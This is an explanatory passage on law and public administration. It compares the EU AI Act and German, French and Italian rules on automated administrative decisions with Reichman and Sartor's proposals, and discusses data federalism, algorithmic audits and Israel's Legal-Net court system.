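Most duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice their own tendency to defer to it, disregard its output and stop it. These requirements closely match what Reichman and Sartor want from a human in the loop, but they apply to fewer programs. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote, so it would probably have excluded Robodebt, which averaged people's income by a simple formula. The EU contributor to *Case 1* also doubts that the restaurant bonus counts as an essential benefit.

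Article 27 goes further than Reichman and Sartor's safeguards, which are less specific. Before first using most systems listed in Annex III, a public body must assess whom the system will affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even when an official takes the final decision, which makes it broader than the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions. It does not expressly require the explanation to state legal grounds, although the "main elements" of a refusal could reasonably include them.

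Little of this helps a claimant yet, because Articles 14 and 27 don't currently bind a benefits agency. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervision were late. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III.

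The date when Article 86 starts to apply is less certain, because it is in a different chapter of the Act. The law firm Steptoe says that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their old dates, which would mean August 2026 for Article 86. But the right exists only if the system is high-risk, and the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until 2027. A claimant who needs an explanation now would do better to rely on the GDPR or national law.

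The amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. This moves the law further from Reichman and Sartor, who rely on training officials.

The Act is stricter on scores than they are. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The Omnibus left this ban in place.

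### Germany, France and Italy

National law comes closest to Reichman and Sartor's four conditions for handing a decision to a machine. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the official has no discretion or room for judgement. In decision 2018-765 DC, the French Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets an algorithm alone make individual administrative decisions, subject to several safeguards. The Italian Council of State's 2019 rulings arose from a computerised procedure that assigned teachers to posts.

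| Condition | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical use of a clear norm | Yes: no discretion or room for judgement | The agency must control the algorithm and be able to explain it in detail | The agency must translate the formula into a legal rule; discretion is no bar |
| Minor importance | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Simple, verifiable data | The agency must consider relevant facts the program would miss | Sensitive personal data excluded | Courts can check the data |
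| Appeal that ends with a human | Yes, in court | Yes, and an official reviewing the decision may not rely on the algorithm alone | Yes, with full review in court |

None of the three systems limits automation to minor matters, so all of them are more permissive here than Reichman and Sartor. The German rule is otherwise close to their position, though it assumes that some norms leave no discretion, which they would dispute. The rule also doesn't govern most social security decisions. A separate German statute allows those to be fully automated unless a case gives reason for an official to handle it.

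France is stricter in two respects. Reichman and Sartor would allow an algorithm alone to decide the first appeal, but the Constitutional Council does not. The Council also ruled that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This would prevent agencies from relying solely on many of the programs that Reichman and Sartor call discretionary algorithms. An agency also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose main features it must keep secret.

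The Italian rulings differ most from the chapter. They require the agency to explain its formula as a legal rule that people can understand, which is close to a legal explanation. They also give people a right to have an official involved, with exceptions based on Article 22. But they accept automation of discretionary decisions, provided that officials weigh the interests when they build and test the algorithm. Reichman and Sartor's account of exceptions suggests a problem with this, because officials who program a ban on vehicles in the park may not foresee that an ambulance will need to enter.

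### What a successful challenge achieves

Reichman and Sartor say little about what should happen after a person wins an appeal. National law is more specific, including on what counts as a decision that can be appealed. *Case 1* describes a Dutch applicant for pandemic support whose online form stopped with a message that his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that a screenshot of this message was not a decision, which would have left him nothing to challenge. An Amsterdam court ruled in 2022 that it was a decision.

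In France, a decision that doesn't mention the algorithm behind it is void. In Germany, the restaurant owner would probably have no right to a hearing before the refusal, because the courts don't require one when someone is only applying for a benefit. The missing reasons would make the refusal defective, but the agency could supply them during the court case. If she were eligible, the court would award the bonus directly. If the agency still had discretion, the court would order a new decision without the algorithm.

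The German rule that lets an agency give its reasons late avoids repeating a procedure when the result was right, but it weakens the main argument for requiring reasons. If an agency can wait to see who sues before it explains a refusal, it has less incentive to think about the grounds when it designs the program.

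## How can software and shared data shift power within the state and over judges?

An appeal deals with one decision at a time. Software can also change which part of the state holds power, and individual claimants may have no reason to complain about that.

Reichman and Sartor analyse this in terms of legal competence, the authority to decide a matter. The law limits competence by subject, person, territory and time. For example, a housing inspector may enter rented flats but not assess taxes, and only in her own city, while she holds the post and before her warrant expires. Legal systems often divide competence among different bodies so that they can check one another. Algorithms, by contrast, are "designed to integrate and optimise". A program that predicts which landlords break the law will probably be more accurate with tax records, data from neighbouring cities and files from ten years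 ago, but using any of these would cross a limit that the law placed on the inspector.

Reichman and Sartor argue that access to data is itself a form of power, and that people can abuse it. On their view, the inspector's access matters even if she still decides only about housing.

### Data federalism

They see advantages in a single database for all agencies. The state can protect one store more easily than many and log every use of it. Agencies contradict one another less, and citizens and officials have more chances to notice an error. But a single store is also a more valuable target for hackers and for any faction that captures the government. With access to all the data, such a faction could favour its supporters, discriminate against others and use algorithms to manage public opinion.

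Reichman and Sartor propose "data federalism", in which agencies keep their own data and must justify any request for another agency's data before getting it. Monitors can follow the use of the data in real time, and reviewers can examine it afterwards. The technical protocols must record enough for a reviewer to detect misuse. The system slows access and requires more spending on monitoring. In 2021 they thought regulators had too little incentive to develop such arrangements.

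A single data store could both help and harm the woman who lost housing support because of an old record. She could correct the record once, whereas with separate stores she might correct it at the housing office while the tax office kept the wrong version. But before she corrected it, the error might also have cost her a tax credit.

Reichman and Sartor don't specify who would judge an agency's justification. If both agencies answer to the same minister, the request could become a formality. An independent regulator or a court would be a stronger but slower check. A school should probably need little justification to check one address, while the police should need a great deal to get everyone's.

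### Private suppliers and algorithmic audits

Power can also shift from the state to companies. When a company owns the data or the program, the state may in effect have delegated legal authority to it. Reichman and Sartor are wary of calling such an arrangement a partnership, because the term implies that the company shares in regulating. The company may serve its own interests or gain too much influence over the agency. For example, a firm that charges for each suspicious claim it finds would profit from a program that flags too many.

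Reichman and Sartor also describe an accountability gap, where the government is responsible for a decision it cannot understand or explain. Trade secrecy is one cause, as in *Loomis*, but an agency without staff who can read the code would have the same problem even if the code were public. They cite a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to apply the American state action doctrine to suppliers. Under this doctrine, constitutional limits on government can also bind private bodies that act for it. That could let a claimant sue the supplier too, but it wouldn't help the agency understand the software it had bought.

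Auditing algorithms with other algorithms might help with that. Reichman and Sartor mainly discuss audits of companies, but the idea also applies to the state's own programs. The auditing program would look for algorithms that use unlawful criteria or pursue unlawful outcomes. Suppose an auditor gives a fraud program 1,000 pairs of claims that are identical except for the postcode, and the program treats the two claims differently in 120 pairs. The postcode clearly affects the result, but a person still has to decide whether the law allows that. The test also covers only the factors the auditor thought to vary, so a test of postcodes would miss a penalty for filing at night.

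Reichman and Sartor think such audits are technically complex but may be feasible. The audits would also require qualified staff, institutions with a reason to act on the findings, and perhaps new procedures for courts that investigate misuse. An agency that audits itself may improve its software, but the audit divides power only if someone else controls it.

### The state as user, superuser and regulator

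The state may not audit algorithms wholeheartedly. Reichman and Sartor point out that it wants to get more out of them as an executive but has to restrain them as a regulator. Haber and Reichman describe a related conflict in *The User, the Superuser, and the Regulator*, though that paper is about cyber operations and surveillance rather than automated decisions about individuals.

In their account, the state is first a user, which depends like any other customer on the companies that supply its networks and software. It is also a "superuser", one of the few bodies that can attack, defend or spy on digital systems on a scale that affects nearly everyone else. Third, it is a regulator, with its powers spread across many agencies. Users want the regulator to protect them and provide a stable environment for innovation. Superusers want exemptions, and in return they offer to cooperate with the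 regulator's plans and to keep an advantage over adversaries.

If someone discovers a flaw in a common operating system, a health ministry that uses the system wants the manufacturer to repair it, but an intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The regulator then has to choose between two parts of the same state. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Cyberspace, Cyber Attacks, and Cyber Protection* (2023) calls this the problem of the "state of many hats", and points out that the state also owns critical infrastructure. A welfare ministry that both runs a fraud program and audits it has a milder version of this problem.

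### How a forecast can harden into a rule

Power can also shift inside a single office, when officials follow a message that 97 per cent of similar cases ended the same way. Reichman and Sartor fear that this strengthens the "normative power of the actual", meaning that the office's usual practice becomes the standard for what it should do.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications for emergency rent support, grants 30 and refuses 970. The next year rents rise sharply, and 60 of 1,000 applicants deserve support. But the officials have seen the software's message that 97 per cent of applications are refused, so they skim most of the files and notice only half of the deserving cases. They again grant 30, and the software again reports 97 per cent. The figure looks accurate because officials relied on it, and nobody learns that the office wrongly turned away 30 people.

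This is close to Pound's fear of a "petrified" law that cannot meet new needs. It is also a problem for the separation of powers, because no legislature or minister decided that the office should refuse 97 per cent of applicants. Applicants could have challenged a minister's order in court, but a statistic on an official's screen is a much less obvious thing to challenge.

Forecasts of court rulings could have similar effects. Reichman and Sartor think that reliable ones might reduce litigation and make the law more certain, but might also make judges and officials conform. If lawyers advise clients to drop any case with a 3 per cent chance of winning, judges will never hear some arguments that could have changed the law.

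The chapter also mentions a possible reply, which is that coding an interpretation of the law requires stating it exactly, so critics have something specific to criticize, and any correction then reaches every user at once. This is a good answer for programs built from written rules, but a neural network may contain no stated interpretation to criticize. An agency that uses a neural network could at least have officials decide a random sample of files without seeing its predictions, then compare their decisions with those predictions.

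### How Israel built Legal-Net

Reichman's most detailed study of software and official power is about judges and Legal-Net, a system that manages cases but doesn't decide them. Legal-Net schedules hearings and receives documents from lawyers, and judges in Israel's magistrate and district courts have to write their decisions in it. By 2017, about 2,700 judges and court staff used it on an average day. To write its history, Reichman and colleagues studied documents and held ten interviews between 2014 and 2016, mostly with people who had designed the system or run the courts. In retrospect, they identify four approaches to technology in this history, though the people involved didn't necessarily see their work this way.

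In the early 1990s, administrators had no reliable count of the cases in the courts. Clerks kept handwritten ledgers, sometimes in pencil, and a central computer recorded little more than when cases opened and closed. Under the first, administrative approach, technology was simply a way to cope with a growing caseload. But an interim system that linked courtrooms also produced monthly reports on each judge's productivity, and Chief Justice Aharon Barak and the director of courts summoned judges whose reports were weak.

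Judge Dan Arbel, who became director in 1998, had a much more ambitious plan, a structural approach in which software would set firm limits on how judges managed their work. The planned system would allocate cases without letting judges override it, and could have stopped a judge from turning to other work until she finished whatever it classed as urgent. Arbel also wanted paperless courts. A courtroom in Ramla began testing electronic evidence and video recording in May 2001, but its judge found that the technology distracted him from judging.

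Many judges resented the plan, and much of the technology wasn't ready. In July 2000 the administration had invited companies to bid for a system that nobody had yet specified in detail. Only one company bid, at a price above the official estimate. The committee rejected the offer, and the finance ministry took back the budget.

The administration then built the system one module at a time and asked judges and clerks what they needed. Reichman and colleagues call this approach managerial-integrative, because the consultation gave separate courts and offices a sense of belonging to one organisation. The approach also required decisions about who could see which information about whom, so it too created a hierarchy, though less openly than Arbel's plan had.

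The fourth approach started from values. Barak wanted the courts to be transparent and accountable, partly because he expected reliable figures to show that judges were overworked and needed more money and colleagues. Judge Boaz Okon, the system's chief designer, thought that nudging judges through their reputations would work better than forcing them. He divided civil procedure and the main criminal procedures into 48 standard stages. His team then built these stages into business process management software, which companies use to supervise assembly lines.

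### What the system shows about judges

Legal-Net sets an expected time for each stage and alerts a judge who exceeds it. The design included a second alert a month later, which would also go to the judge's supervisor, usually the president of the court. According to one interviewee, the team hid this second alert after judges objected. Judges may ignore an alert, but the system keeps a record of it.

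Senior managers can compare how long individual judges spend on each type of motion and how often they grant it. Ordinary judges can see their own detailed statistics, statistics for whole courts, and the number and status of their colleagues' cases. The public can obtain some of the data too. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had asked how long cases had been pending and which judges were hearing them.

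Although none of this determines how a judge must rule, Reichman and colleagues worry that a judge who fears looking slow may hurry a complex case or push the parties to settle. They also worry that someone could use the data to profile judges, for instance by how receptive each is to certain procedural moves, and then manipulate them.

Their main claim is that Legal-Net changed how judges understand their work, from "retail" to "wholesale" justice. In retail justice, a judge concentrates on deciding each case well. In wholesale justice, the court is a production line, and its success depends on how smoothly it applies the law to many cases. The designers did not intend this change. Justice ministers and the parliamentary committee responsible for the courts played little or no part in building Legal-Net, so if the judge's role did change, it changed without much democratic debate.

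The figures can also help a judge challenge how managers distribute cases, by showing that she has more work than her colleagues. When the article appeared in 2020, the courts were also developing weights for the time that different proceedings take. The purpose of the weights had widened from planning budgets to setting how much work each judge should complete. Suppose one judge closes 60 simple cases in a month and another closes 40 that typically take twice as long. The first judge has the higher raw count, but weighting puts the second ahead by 80 to 60. However, a weight describes a typical case, so a judge who spends extra time on an unusual one will still look slow.

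### How strong the evidence is

The study is a good source on how Legal-Net came about, since the interviewees took part in those events. It is a weaker source on what happened to judging. Several interviewees were former directors of courts, some of them judges, but Reichman and colleagues didn't survey ordinary judges or compare rulings, settlements or appeals before and after Legal-Net. They also vary in how firmly they state their claim. In their conclusion, they first write that the article demonstrates a reconfiguration of the judicial role, and later that the new technology has "arguably" reconfigured it. Reichman had clerked for Barak, whose principles get much of the credit for the design, although the article is critical of the result.

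The interviews suggest that many judges resisted parts of the system. Fewer than a sixth of about 800 judges worked only with electronic files. The others may have disliked their new role, as Reichman and colleagues suggest, or just preferred to read on paper.

In a 2020 review for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, Jordan Singer draws a lesson about organisations from this history. In Singer's account, court leaders first tried to impose a system that didn't fit the courts' culture, then won judges over but failed to foresee how they would adapt to the system's incentives. Singer says that judges "felt pressure to resolve all their open matters quickly" and that case management became more efficient. The article is more tentative, as it mostly describes what judges might do and measures neither effect.

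Firmer evidence that measuring judges changes their behaviour comes from the United States. Reichman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Singer and Judge William Young of federal courts, which report on pending motions twice a year. Judges decided sharply more motions in the two weeks before each deadline. This shows that reporting can affect when judges decide, but not that it makes their decisions worse.

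It is also unclear how far Israel's experience applies elsewhere. Reichman and colleagues knew of no other court platform that combined so many functions, and US federal courts have a long tradition of setting their own administrative rules. In Israel, Legal-Net's records could help test the claim about wholesale justice. Researchers could check whether settlements become more common just before an alert is due, and whether higher courts overturn more of the rulings judges make then.
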